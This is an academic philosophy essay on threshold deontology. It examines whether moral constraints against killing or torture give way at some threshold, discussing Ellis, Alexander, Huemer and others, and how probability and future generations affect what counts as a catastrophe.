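Philosophers usually assume that when a threshold is reached, it is reached for everybody. Löschke (2025), in *Agent-Relative Deontological Thresholds*, argues that friendship can make a difference, so that a person may be permitted, or even required, to do for a friend what would be impermissible to do for a stranger. His main case comes from the film *Death in Brunswick*, in which Carl, a cook, accidentally kills a colleague who lunges at him and begs his friend Dave not to call the police. Dave helps him hide the body in someone else's coffin, and both later lie to the dead man's widow and son. Löschke sees good reasons to believe that Dave was morally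 required to help, although someone who barely knew Carl would have been wrong to do the same.

He explains this by what friends know. Dave has known Carl's better qualities for years and can reasonably judge that Carl doesn't deserve prison for an accident. Dave can therefore reasonably regard Carl's imprisonment as a moral catastrophe, while a stranger who knows only about the death cannot. The same explanation is meant to exclude favouritism. A politician can't reasonably think it a catastrophe if his unqualified children fail to get government jobs. Nor could Dave permissibly help if Carl had killed the man deliberately and cruelly.

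Löschke uses "moral catastrophe" as a technical term for any outcome bad enough to lift the constraint. A sliding scale needs some term like this, because people may break a small promise to prevent quite a small harm. But calling an outcome a catastrophe in this sense can't help to show that the constraint is lifted, because that is already part of what the term means. One man's prison sentence is also far less serious than the disasters that made thresholds attractive. The widow and her son might reasonably ask why Dave's good opinion of Carl entitles him to deceive them.

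It is also doubtful that the threshold itself varies. If Carl's character is what makes his imprisonment so bad, it is equally bad whoever considers it, and Dave just has better evidence of how bad it is. Löschke replies that experience of a friend's goodness is a more certain kind of knowledge than any report of it. Even if so, this shows that Dave can better tell whether the threshold has been reached, not that his threshold is lower. In the virus case, friendship would add nothing even on Löschke's account, since anyone can judge that the hundred million don't deserve to die without having known them.

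## Are thresholds arbitrary or incoherent?

Threshold deontologists rarely say where a threshold lies. Nagel gave the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of an evil large enough to override the ban on killing one, but why would forty-nine be too few? If there is no reason to choose one number over the next, a theory that forbids the doctors to operate at the lower number and permits it at the higher one seems to settle a question of life and death arbitrarily.

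### One more life

In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Anthony Ellis (1992) imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless he murders another innocent person. He calls murdering one person to save one "Act 1", murdering one to save two "Act 2", and so on up to "Act 400". A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right. According to Ellis, this seems to commit her to four claims that can't all be true.

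1. At some number, the act changes from wrong to right.
2. Nobody can specify that number except arbitrarily.
3. That number marks the difference between right and wrong.
4. The difference between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

Larry Alexander, who complained that thresholds turn people into expendable resources, asks whether the threshold for killing is 2 lives, 20, 200 or 2,000, "and why?"

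This objection mixes three complaints: that the threshold is vague, that nobody can know where it is, and that nothing in the theory explains why it is there.

Vagueness is the least serious of these problems. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are certainly bald. Similarly, Act 1 could be clearly wrong and Act 400 clearly right, with a stretch of unclear cases between them and no last wrong act. Ellis accepts that this is possible. He even suggests that murdering someone to save fifty-six people and the manuscript of a good novel falls between Act 56 and Act 57. But he denies that vagueness solves the problem. Red shades into orange without a sharp boundary, but the blurred region can't lie anywhere in the spectrum we like. With killing, he thinks, putting the blurred region between 50 and 60 lives is as arbitrary as putting it between 7 and 20.

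Perhaps there is a correct number and people don't know it. Ellis compares this with the belief that a foetus becomes a person at some exact but unknown moment. He thinks that belief is false but sensible, because there might be more to learn about what a person is. But he can't see what more anyone could learn about twenty-seven deaths that would explain why the threshold was at Act 27. He seems right about the deaths. However, philosophers still disagree about what makes killing wrong and why some ways of killing are worse than others, so there may well be more to learn about how serious a wrong the deaths have to outweigh.

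Ellis cares most about the complaint that nothing explains the line. He traces it to a difference in kind between the two sides' reasons. Deontologists hold that murder is wrong in itself, apart from its results, while the reason to save the hostages is entirely about results. He doubts that anyone can weigh the two against each other. By contrast, someone rushing a heart-attack patient to hospital along an empty road may have a good excuse for breaking the speed limit. People will disagree about exactly when the excuse is good enough, but they know what to argue about, because the limit and the rush to hospital both serve to protect life and limb. Ellis scorns the suggestion that a wise person could settle the moral case by "judgement". He says that judgement must be based on considerations, and that appealing to it only names the problem.

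Part of this objection applies to every theory that divides acts into right and wrong, because each has cases in which a tiny difference changes the verdict. For a utilitarian, one extra unit of happiness can do it. The verdict can also switch without a jump in the strength of the reasons. If only the lives above the threshold count, the case for killing at 1,001 is stronger than the case against by a single life. Nozick did accept a jump. In a remark that Ellis quotes, he wrote that he "did not imagine the transition as smooth" and compared it to catastrophe theory, the mathematics of discontinuous change. But threshold deontologists, unlike utilitarians, usually can't explain why the verdict switches where it does.

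Ellis's claim that the two considerations can't be weighed is less convincing. People often compare things that share no common measure. Someone can be sure that a friend's wedding matters more than a quiet evening at home and less than a child's life, without a scale that measures all three. A deontologist could likewise be confident about Act 1 and Act 400 but have no verdict on Act 27. Ellis would reply that she still owes a reason for her confidence, since he grants her those two verdicts only for the sake of argument. But hardly any judgment about conflicting duties would meet that standard.

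### Where a reason might come from

Michael Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, answers Alexander's charge that thresholds are an arbitrary addition made only to save deontology from counterexamples. He argues that whether the charge holds depends on why constraints prevail below the threshold.

Constraints might prevail by excluding other considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that deontologists need something like Joseph Raz's idea of a "protected reason", which both supports an act and removes the normal force of competing reasons. If constraints work this way, it is hard to explain how five deaths could have no force against the ban on killing while a hundred million deaths have enough to defeat it. But Moore holds that the same principle applies below and above the threshold, namely that the most stringent obligation prevails. On this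 view, the surgeon may not kill one patient to save five because his duty not to kill is more stringent than his duty to save them. In the virus case, the duty to save a hundred million people is more stringent than the duty not to kill.

This is a good answer to the charge that thresholds are foreign to deontology. It doesn't supply a number for the threshold, because it still needs an account of what makes one duty more stringent than another. Moore recognises that this account must not beg the question, as it would if "the more stringent duty" just meant "the duty that wins".

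Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, proposes a way to find the thresholds. He agrees with Ellis that no scale measures both the wrongness of a killing and the badness of the deaths it would prevent. But he thinks that people give weight to both in ordinary moral thinking, and that moderate deontology is only meant to organize that thinking. He therefore replaces the single threshold with a range. Up to Act 49, say, murder is wrong. From Act 50 to Act 100 it is permitted but not required, and beyond Act 100 it is required. To find the ends of the range, researchers would ask people about many imaginary cases and average their answers. The range begins where people's intuitions become "fuzzy" and ends where they become clear again. Cook would do this separately for each culture, and he doubts that any culture's answer is closer to the truth than another's.

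Alexander said that even if nearly everyone's intuition favoured a threshold of 56, he would want a deeper explanation of why that should settle anything. Ellis similarly thought that agreement on 50 would be a bizarre mystery if nobody could give a reason for it. He added that people must be able to criticise their own group's morality, which would be impossible if the group's agreement made a judgment correct. Cook replies that no deeper explanation is needed for a theory of common sense, and that people can revise their intuitions through reflection and argument.

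Surveys could tell us what people think. Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues argue in *Trolley Problems Reimagined* that earlier research oversimplified people's moral psychology by relying on thought experiments about killing one person to save five. They recommend varying the ratio of lives saved to lives lost, which Cook's method would require. But an average answer is a strange basis for somebody's right to life. If the average in her country were 200, a reformer who argued that the threshold should be 2,000 would be mistaken until she had persuaded enough people, and then she would be correct. Most of those surveyed would also be more likely to need rescuing than to be the one person killed. And Cook sets aside the intuitions of absolutists and consequentialists as contrary to common sense, so his survey couldn't show that there is no threshold. His method is more believable as a way to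 collect evidence about where the threshold lies than as an account of what puts it there.

### Puzzles at the line

Even if someone could justify a particular threshold, the theory might have absurd results near it. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes several such cases, which Cook quotes and answers. Alexander sets the threshold for torturing an innocent person at 100 lives. Suppose instead that it is 1,000.

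A terrorist has hidden a bomb among 999 hostages. The police hold his mother, who had nothing to do with his plans, and they believe he will reveal the location if they torture her. If the threshold for torturing her is 1,000 lives, they may not do it to save 999. A man in a wheelchair is far enough from the bomb to survive it, though it might injure him. The police trick him into moving closer, so that he too will die if the bomb goes off. That puts 1,000 people in danger, so the torture is now permitted. The police torture the mother, the terrorist talks, and everyone else goes home unharmed. The man in the wheelchair is probably better off too, since he has escaped the risk of injury.

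Alexander adds that asking the man to move wouldn't have worked. Threshold deontologists should deny that people can make torture permissible by volunteering to stand near a bomb. So the police could make torture permissible only by deceiving him.

Cook answers that the police were wrong to lure the man, because they used him as a means to using someone else. He allows that luring him would be permissible if a million lives were at stake, but not when the torture it makes possible is barely justified. This explains why the trick was wrong, but not what the police may do once it has worked. A threshold deontologist could add that people can't expand what they are permitted to do by creating the danger themselves. But suppose an officer who had no part in the trick arrives and finds 1,000 people near a bomb. He may apparently torture the mother, although his colleagues may not. And if the man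 had wandered in by accident, the mother would have lost her protection because a stranger took a wrong turn.

That last result is unpleasant, but it follows from having a threshold, since somebody has to be the thousandth person. If the threshold is vague, moving one man no longer clearly changes what the police may do, although moving a few hundred might.

In another case, the 1,000 hostages are in different places, each with a bomb. The police begin torturing the mother, and the terrorist gives up the location of one hostage. Only 999 are still in danger. If the police must now stop, they have tortured her to save one person, which the theory was supposed to forbid, and the danger to the other 999 has only helped justify the torture. Cook replies that the police shouldn't stop, because the torture is one continuing process, justified from start to finish if it saves all 1,000. On this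 view, if the terrorist stops talking after revealing 500 locations, none of the torture was justified.

This avoids the absurd result, but it makes the permissibility of the first minute of torture depend on what the terrorist does hours later, when the police can act only on what they expect. A sliding scale is a better reply. Once the mother has suffered part of the torture, the remaining harm is smaller, so fewer lives may be enough to justify finishing it. The police could then continue after one hostage was safe, but would have to stop if only a few were still in danger.

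Alexander's remaining case has two innocent victims. The police torture both the terrorist's brother and his sister to save 1,000 people, although saving that many would justify torturing only one of them. Alexander asks whether the police violated the rights of both siblings or of just one, and if one, whose. It seems best to say that they violated the rights of both. The 1,000 lives could have justified torturing either sibling but not both, and the police never chose which one the justification applied to. Each sibling can therefore complain that the police lacked sufficient reason to torture them both. This result is awkward for a theory that assigns each person a separate threshold, but it hardly makes the theory contradictory.

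### Two wrongs that leave everyone better off

In *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, Huemer (2009) tries to derive a contradiction from what he calls Weak Deontology, the principle that at least one way of harming people is wrong even when it produces a greater but comparable benefit for others. This principle leaves open whether a vastly greater benefit could make such a harm permissible, so absolutists and threshold deontologists both accept it.

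Mary works in a prison where others are unjustly torturing two prisoners, A and B, with electric currents. She can't stop the torture, but she can turn two dials. The first raises A's pain by one unit and lowers B's by two. The second raises B's pain by one unit and lowers A's by two. She turns both.

| | A's pain | B's pain |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 |
| After the first dial | 4 | 1 |
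| After both dials | 2 | 2 |

If Weak Deontology is true, Mary seems to act wrongly when she turns the first dial, because she tortures A harder for B's benefit, and again when she then turns the second, because she tortures B harder for A's benefit. Huemer adds a principle he calls Two Wrongs: if it is wrong to do one thing, and wrong to do another given that one does the first, then it is wrong to do both. It follows that Mary may not turn both dials, even though doing so helps both prisoners and harms nobody.

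The phrase "given that one does the first" handles cases like a bomb that will go off unless an expert cuts two wires at the same time. Cutting either wire alone would be wrong, but given that the expert is cutting the red wire, he ought to cut the blue one too. Huemer also assumes that whether some behaviour is permissible can't depend on whether we count it as one act or two. Mary would obviously be permitted to use a single dial that lowered both prisoners' pain by one unit, and it would be absurd to forbid the same result because it takes two dials.

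*The biggest problem with deontology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, poses the same puzzle with computer programs instead of electric shocks. One program steals a dollar from A and gives B two dollars, and the other steals a dollar from B and gives A two. Running both leaves each person a dollar richer.

Huemer considers several replies. One is that the prisoners might consent to the pair of adjustments, but he can describe prisoners so indignant at being tortured at all that they refuse any increase. Another is that turning the second dial might compensate A for what the first did to him, but a thief who has stolen $100 from one person may not steal $50 from another to compensate the first. A deontologist could also exempt sets of acts that benefit everyone they affect. Huemer finds this ad hoc, and objects that it makes the prisoners' rights depend on the past in odd ways. If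 Mary finds A's pain at 4 and B's at 1, and can't remember whether she or another guard turned the first dial, it seems silly that she must find out before she may turn the second. He also imagines that Mary turns the first dial, quits, and meets the same two prisoners ten years later in another prison, where she turns only the second dial. Most deontologists would say that she acts wrongly both times. Huemer asks why shortening the gap to one second should change that.

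The obvious reply is that what matters is whether Mary has a plan, not how long she waits between the two acts. If she turns the first dial as half of a plan that will leave A better off, she is not sacrificing him for B. B has no good claim to keep an improvement that was available only as part of the exchange. If she turns the dials ten years apart and without a plan, the two acts are separate sacrifices. This reply makes what Mary may do depend on what she intends, or at least on what she is going to do, and some philosophers will dislike that. It also doesn't help if Mary would have turned either dial on its own, as Huemer supposes she might. Huemer thinks that consequentialism offers the only natural way out, though he admits that it too has strongly counterintuitive results. *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?*, a blog post that builds on his article, describes him as a deontologist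 with no good solution.

Huemer's paradox is no reason to prefer absolutism, since an absolutist who forbids torture also has to explain what Mary may do. But Huemer's principles do cause problems for some threshold formulas. Suppose that one bomb will kill 600 people, another will kill 600 others, and disarming each requires killing a different bystander. Under the additive rule from the earlier table, one killing has to save 1,000 people and two killings have to save 1,001. The rule therefore forbids each killing on its own, which saves only 600 people whether or not the other takes place, but permits the pair, which saves 1,200. The combined rule, which requires saving 1,100 when two people are killed, gives the same result. Any rule with a fixed amount K above zero will do this for some pair of killings. The multiplicative rule requires saving 2,000 and so forbids the pair, but it is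 also the rule that forbids using Wonnell's bomb to save the human race.

A threshold deontologist can avoid this problem by applying the threshold to each victim rather than to each act. Killing either bystander would save 600 people, which is below the threshold, so neither killing is permissible, however the killings are grouped into acts. But the earlier explosion, which kills ten people to save 1,009, may pass this test, because each death is part of what it takes to save all 1,009.

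### Hoping that others do wrong

*Moderate Deontology Requires Thinking...*, a post on the philosophy blog Bentham's Bulldog, presents a puzzle about several agents. Suppose the threshold for killing one person is 100 lives. One man stands in the centre, with 12 people in a ring around him and 144 in an outer ring. He must either kill one person or pass the choice to the 12. Each of the 12 must then either kill one person or pass the choice to 12 people in the outer ring, who must each kill one person.

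Each person in the second ring compares one killing with 12 deaths. Since 12 is well below 100, all of them should pass. But if they do, 144 people die, which is above the threshold, so the man in the centre should kill someone himself. He may pass only if enough people in the second ring will wrongly choose to kill. If k of them kill and the others pass, the number of deaths is

k + 12 × (12 − k) = 144 − 11k.

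This falls below 100 only when k is at least 5. So the man in the centre may refuse to infringe rights himself only if at least five other people will do wrong. The post calls it implausible that other people's wrongdoing could count in favour of an act.

A commenter on the post seems right to answer that the man in the centre should decide based on whether more than 100 people will die if he passes. The wrongdoing isn't itself a reason to pass, and matters only because it happens to keep the number down. A power cut that prevented five of the 12 from passing would matter in the same way.

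A deontologist will often have to separate what people may do from what others may hope they will do. *Should Deontologists Assist With Wrongdoing?* gives Mary's two dials to two different people, each of whom can lower one victim's pain by two units by raising the other's by one. Neither person can defend her act as half of her own plan, so an absolutist may have to say that both act wrongly. Yet anyone who cares about the victims will hope that both go ahead. The ring case adds only that, with a threshold, such a hope can affect what a person may do.

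### A mixed theory, or a morality of degrees

Saul Smilansky argued in 2003 that deontologists can't be moderate. Suppose that terrorists will destroy a city unless officials punish an innocent man. Smilansky allows that punishing him might be the right decision, but he says nobody could make it *as a deontologist*, because punishing the innocent is a paradigm of injustice. Someone who follows constraints up to a threshold, and consequences beyond it, holds two moral principles, so he thinks we should call her a pluralist. He insists that the name matters, because calling her a deontologist hides how mixed ordinary morality is.

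Cook replies that the mixture is far from even. If killing one person is permissible only when it saves fifty, constraints have about fifty times the weight of consequences. Constraints also still matter above the threshold, where infringing a right remains wrong in one respect even if it is right overall. Below the threshold, however, Cook holds that letting the bad consequences happen is not wrong in any respect. He concedes that a view with very low thresholds might deserve Smilansky's label.

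The size of the ratio seems the wrong thing to argue about, since ratios of four to one and fifty to one don't differ in kind. A better reason to call the view deontological is that it forbids a person to commit one murder to prevent two others, which no amount of concern about murders would explain. Smilansky is right that the theory has two sources, but that is a defect only if they can't be combined, and he himself describes people who hold the view as sensible.

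Martin Peterson's 2025 paper "Dutilitarianism" defends a compromise on which both consequences and duties make acts right or wrong. Peterson argues that combining them does cause trouble, and that the solution is gradualism, the view that rightness and wrongness come in degrees. He adapts a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. Arrow showed that when there are at least three options, no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a few reasonable-looking conditions unless one voter's preferences always prevail. Peterson replaces the voters with moral theories. Any compromise that meets Arrow's other conditions then has a "dictator", a single theory whose verdicts the compromise always repeats, which makes it a poor compromise. Peterson would drop the condition that the combined theory must rank every pair of acts, which leaves a grey area where an act can be partly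 right and partly wrong.

Seidel (2026), in *How to make progress in moral theory?*, rejects this argument. Somebody whose preferences always match an election result might be a dictator or just a perfect predictor. Similarly, a mixed theory could always agree with utilitarianism about *which* acts are right but disagree about *why*, since duties could make some of those acts right. Seidel also points out that some mixed theories might have a utilitarian dictator and others a deontological one, so mixed theories as a group could still be a compromise.

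Threshold deontologists have a simpler reply, which is that Arrow's theorem concerns only methods that use rankings alone. A ranking shows that a utilitarian prefers operating on the immune woman to leaving her alone, but not whether the difference is five lives or a hundred million, and a threshold depends on the size of that difference. The theorem therefore gives threshold deontologists no reason to become gradualists.

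Defenders of thresholds might want to accept gradualism anyway, because it would remove the sudden switch at the line. If the threshold is around 1,000, killing one person to save 999 could be almost as right as it is wrong, and saving one more would change the balance only slightly. Ellis had already been willing to accept degrees of wrongness, because one wrong can be more serious than another, although a prohibition doesn't seem to come in degrees. But he saw that this doesn't explain why the balance tips near 1,000 and not near 20. Gradualism is also of limited use to the doctors, who must either operate or not. Seidel notes that moral philosophers already have other ways to give finer verdicts, such as asking how much a person is to blame for a wrong act.

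### Absolutism, consequentialism or a blurred line

An absolutist sets no threshold, so Ellis's question and Alexander's puzzles don't arise for her. But she avoids them only by letting any number of people die, and she still has to explain what Mary may do. A consequentialist avoids all of these problems, including Huemer's, but has to let the surgeon kill one healthy patient to save five. The puzzles would favour one of these theories over the threshold view only if they were a stronger objection to the threshold view than these verdicts are to its rivals.

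Ellis argues that threshold deontology has no good account of its own threshold, but he still suggests keeping a middle position, because people may be more certain that the truth lies between absolutism and consequentialism than they are of either theory. He proposes treating morality as more like law. A legislature that had to write an exception to the law against murder would use the law's aims to find a reasonable range for the threshold, then pick a point within it. That choice would be arbitrary, but no more objectionable than the choice of an age of majority. On this view, murder would no longer be wrong simply in itself, since the prohibition would exist for the sake of its aims. Most deontologists will reject that, but they could accept part of the proposal. Their theory would have to justify only a rough range, and public institutions could choose a figure within it when officials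 need one.

This favours a vague threshold, though the account is incomplete. Vagueness greatly weakens the puzzles about a single extra hostage, and Moore explains why a believer in constraints might expect them to give way at some point. Nobody has explained why they should give way near 1,000 rather than near 50 or 100,000. How much that matters depends on the size of the disaster. A hundred million deaths exceed every threshold these philosophers mention, so the doctors in the virus case don't need to know where the threshold is. If the virus were going to kill two thousand people, they would need to know, and they could not work it out from the theory.

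## Probability, numbers and future people: what counts as a catastrophe

The doctors in the virus case know that a hundred million people will die unless they operate, but real officials are rarely so certain. If the doctors thought there was only one chance in a hundred that the virus would spread, the danger might or might not reach the threshold, depending on how a theory of constraints treats probability and whose losses it counts.

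People may be unsure whether an act would infringe anyone's right, or sure that it would but unsure whether it would prevent a catastrophe. Philosophers who write about constraints and risk have mostly discussed the first kind of uncertainty.

### Two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask what an absolutist should do when she can't tell whether an act is of a kind she thinks is always wrong. Two skiers coming down a mountain by different routes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting its skier. Your moral theory tells you to kill culpable aggressors in defence of others but absolutely forbids killing innocent threats. You don't know whether either skier realises what he is doing.

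An absolutist can't refuse every risk of killing an innocent threat, because almost any act has some chance of violating almost any prohibition (Huemer 2010, *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*). Whatever you do this afternoon, for example, might break a promise you have forgotten. But if the constraint applied only when an infringement was certain, it would hardly ever apply. So the absolutist seems to need a probability cut-off somewhere between zero and certainty.

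Suppose the cut-off is 10%, and each skier has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. Either shot is below the cut-off, so you may shoot either skier, whether or not you shoot the other. But if you shoot both, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is

1 − 0.92² = 0.1536,

or about 15%, which is above the cut-off. You may take each shot and yet may not take both.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney replies that you face two separate choices, and that each has to pass the test only by itself, even if you could kill both skiers with one bullet. He admits the awkward consequence that you would be allowed to use one bullet only if you could also have used two. If you could stop the skiers only by shooting them together, you would face a single choice with a 15% risk, and you would have to let twenty people die.

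Huemer shows that the problem also arises in criminal punishment. Suppose courts convict people only when the chance that they are innocent is one in ten thousand. Even with this very strict standard, about a hundred innocent people will be in prison after a million convictions. To keep the total risk of punishing an innocent person below 10%, the courts must stop after roughly a thousand convictions.

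Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008) that the paradox disappears if a constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to his own 8% chance of being wrongly killed, but shooting the other skier doesn't increase that chance. Nobody has a complaint about the combined 15%, so you may shoot both. The courts may also continue, because no single defendant faces more than a small risk. Their view fits well with the separateness of persons, since it doesn't add up risks that fall on different people.

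However, it gives terrible results when an act spreads a risk over many people. In one of Huemer's examples, a soldier can end a just war, and save many more lives than he takes, in either of two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, which is certain to kill a million non-combatants. If no individual may face more than a 10% risk, he may not shoot the brother. But he may launch the missile, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being in the one it hits.

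Huemer prefers to give up absolutism. On his view, if the reason against infringing a right for certain has a finite weight W, the reason against an act with probability p of infringing it has weight p × W. Two 8% risks then weigh as much as one 16% risk, whether one considers the shots separately or together. Tarsney thinks this loses most of what was distinctive about deontology. But W can be far greater than the weight of a death one fails to prevent, so the constraint can still forbid infringing a right to prevent several deaths.

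Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can answer the objection about risk with orthodox expected utility theory, which multiplies values by probabilities. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, sets out four reasonable-looking conditions: a theory should give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid some acts that might not break a constraint, and treat morally equivalent acts alike. He proves that no theory can meet all four if it judges each risky act only by that act's own possible outcomes. He thinks absolutists can meet them with less orthodox decision rules that compare an act with its alternatives.

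### A one per cent chance of eight billion deaths

The doctors know that the operation would infringe the immune woman's right. Their uncertainty is about what will happen if they leave her alone.

Let N be the number of people the catastrophe would kill and T the number of lives at which the constraint gives way. Let p be the amount by which the act would reduce the probability of the catastrophe. This reduction can be much smaller than the probability of the catastrophe. If an operation would cut the chance of a pandemic from 30% to 29%, p is 1%.

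An *expected-value threshold* permits the act if p × N is at least T. A *minimum-probability threshold* requires N to be at least T and p to reach some fixed figure, such as 50%.

Suppose that the virus has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, that the operation would remove this danger, and that T is 1 million. The operation would save an expected 80 million lives, eighty times the threshold. The expected-value rule would permit it even if the chance were only 1 in 8,000, whereas the minimum-probability rule forbids it at 1%.

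| Danger that killing one person would remove | Expected deaths averted | Expected-value threshold of 1 million | Threshold of 1 million with a 50% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of 8 billion deaths | 80 million | Permits | Forbids |
| 0.01% chance of 8 billion deaths | 800,000 | Forbids | Forbids |
| 49% chance of 8 billion deaths | 3.92 billion | Permits | Forbids |
| 51% chance of 1 million deaths | 510,000 | Forbids | Permits |

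The expected-value rule places a heavy burden on the victim, because in ninety-nine out of a hundred cases like the one in the first row, the doctors would kill a woman when the virus would have died out anyway. Small probabilities are also easy to assert and hard to check, so officials who wanted to act could easily cite one to justify it.

But the bottom two rows look worse for the minimum-probability rule. It permits killing someone to remove a 51% chance of a million deaths but forbids killing someone to remove a 49% chance that everyone dies. The rule also has the skiers' problem, with dangers in place of shots. If the world faces a hundred independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. Yet the rule forbids infringing anyone's rights in order to remove any of these dangers.

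A standard of evidence seems a better safeguard than a fixed percentage. An estimate of 1% might come from a hundred similar outbreaks, one of which spread, or it might be a scientist's hunch. Multiplying the probability by the harm gives the same result in both cases. A threshold deontologist could require solid evidence for the estimate before anyone infringes a right, without ruling out any probability as too low in principle. This standard would be hard to meet for new dangers, which have no track record. For advanced AI, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) quotes one estimate of about 10% for an existential catastrophe and another of above 95% for human extinction.

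### People who do not exist yet

A catastrophe today could kill at most about 8 billion people, but if it killed all of them, it would also prevent every later generation from existing. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives 10^16 as his most cautious estimate of the number of people who could live in the future. He assumes that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century. Other estimates are based on humanity spreading into space and creating digital people who live in computer simulations. Torres, who rejects the conclusions usually drawn from such figures, reports estimates of 10^45 people per century in the Milky Way and at least 10^58 in the universe as a whole.

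If these lives count in the same way as those of people alive now, N is at least 10^16. With a threshold of a million, or 10^6, the expected-value rule permits killing an innocent person whenever

p ≥ 10^6 ÷ 10^16 = 10^−10,

which is a reduction in extinction risk of one in ten billion. If N is 10^58, p can be as small as 10^−52. Bostrom himself worked out that reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves at least a hundred million lives in expectation, even on the cautious figure. That is as many people as the virus would kill. So anyone who would operate on the immune woman to stop the virus would apparently have to accept killing her for this tiny reduction as well.

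Raising the threshold hardly helps. At a billion lives, p still needs to be only one in ten million on the cautious figure. Almost any act with some bearing on war, disease or technology might change the risk of extinction by that much. The rule would permit an assassin to kill a politician if her death made nuclear war very slightly less likely. Her death might instead make war slightly more likely, so the assassin would have to compare the two tiny probabilities. A consequentialist would make the same comparison, and the politician's right would no longer affect the result.

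### Limiting what counts

One response is to ignore very small probabilities, so that a one-in-ten-billion reduction in extinction risk would count for nothing. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this "discounting" and notes that it would also help absolutists, who could disregard tiny risks of breaking a constraint. But in *Absolutist AI* (2023), Barrington objects that someone who rounds small probabilities down to zero won't care whether an act has a tiny chance of killing one person or the same chance of killing a billion.

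Barrington would round the *expected* harm rather than the probabilities, so that the danger to a billion people still counts. This is sensible for ordinary risks, but applying it to the harm a killing would avert makes the future lives count again. If 10^58 lives are at stake, the expected loss is enormous even at tiny probabilities. Ignoring small probabilities also wouldn't rule out a 1% reduction in extinction risk, which is not negligible and, on Bostrom's cautious figure, is worth 10^14 lives.

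Another response is to limit aggregation, much as Thomson does for small benefits. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) tries to extend a similar view, called partial aggregation, to cases of risk. Suppose the strength of a person's claim is the size of the harm multiplied by her chance of suffering it. Someone in the distant future whose prospects improve by one part in ten billion then has only a trivial claim, and no number of such claims could outweigh the immune woman's life. Emma Curran uses this kind of reasoning against longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do, arguing that efforts to reduce catastrophic risk are hard to justify to anyone sceptical of aggregation.

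Yet this could also weaken the claims of people alive now. If the virus has a 1% chance of killing everybody, each person has a claim against a 1% risk of death. That may be too slight to set against the woman's near-certain death, in which case 8 billion such claims would not justify the operation either. One could instead compare what people would lose if the disaster happened, since each victim would then lose as much as the woman would. But the people who would never live because of extinction might then count fully too. Francis argues against the most popular versions of both approaches and thinks that people should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people.

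The legal scholar Barbara Fried is more pessimistic. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject, and many adopted this view partly to avoid adding up benefits across people. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2015), Fried doubts that contractualism can avoid this when harms are risks rather than certainties. People who allow driving or building work already accept a risk of serious harm to a few for smaller benefits to many.

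A more direct response denies that merely possible people have claims. Person-affecting views typically imply that nobody is ever required to create extra people, other things being equal (Thornley 2024, *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*). Torres defends a similar view of extinction, that it is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. If so, N can't be much more than 8 billion. The philosopher Derek Parfit, by contrast, held that the difference between peace and a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity is much smaller than the difference between that catastrophe and one that kills everybody.

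Person-affecting views have drawbacks too. If everyone freely decided to have no children, Torres would see nothing bad in the resulting extinction, whereas Henry Sidgwick called universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Thornley uses imaginary cases in which one person divides into two to argue that such views either inherit their rivals' problems or turn out not to be very person-affecting. The views must also be worded carefully, to exclude people who would exist only if the catastrophe didn't happen, but not everyone yet to be born. Someone who buries a bomb set to explode in two hundred years wrongs the people it kills, although none of them is alive when he buries it.

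To test whether the absence of future people should count, suppose that a different virus kills nobody but makes everyone on Earth permanently infertile, and that the only cure requires killing the immune woman. The living would lose a great deal, including any hope of children, and would face a miserable old age, but many people who would allow killing her would be thinking mainly of the end of humanity. They could regard extinction as one very great loss without counting 10^16 missing lives. Torres lists arguments that treat it in roughly this way, such as that humanity would leave important projects unfinished, or that the universe would lose its only moral agents.

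If extinction were as bad as 80 billion deaths, ten times the number of people alive, a killing would have to reduce the risk by at least 1 in 80,000 to meet a threshold of a million expected deaths. The constraint would still forbid killing in most circumstances. But the size of the future would stop mattering beyond a certain point, and nothing explains why the limit should be 80 billion rather than 800 billion. Still, a limit is more believable than making a woman's right to life depend on a guess about how many people will live in distant galaxies.

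A defender of constraints might instead hold that only *wrongs* can count towards a threshold. People who are never born suffer no wrong, so only the wrongs done to the living would count in an extinction. This prevents Bostrom's numbers from overriding the constraint. But a virus wrongs nobody, so this view, like the utilitarianism of rights, gives the doctors no case for operating to stop one.

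Counting wrongs to future people also creates a problem for constraints. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out in "The Paralysis Argument" (2021) that driving to the shops slightly changes traffic, and so changes when people meet and which children they conceive. Over the centuries, the trip will probably cause many deaths that wouldn't otherwise have occurred and prevent many others. If causing a harm is much harder to justify than failing to prevent one, people should apparently do as little as possible, which Mogensen and MacAskill regard as absurd. Defenders of constraints can reply that the driver has no idea whom he will harm and doesn't use anybody as a means, but they then have to give up a simple ban on causing harm.

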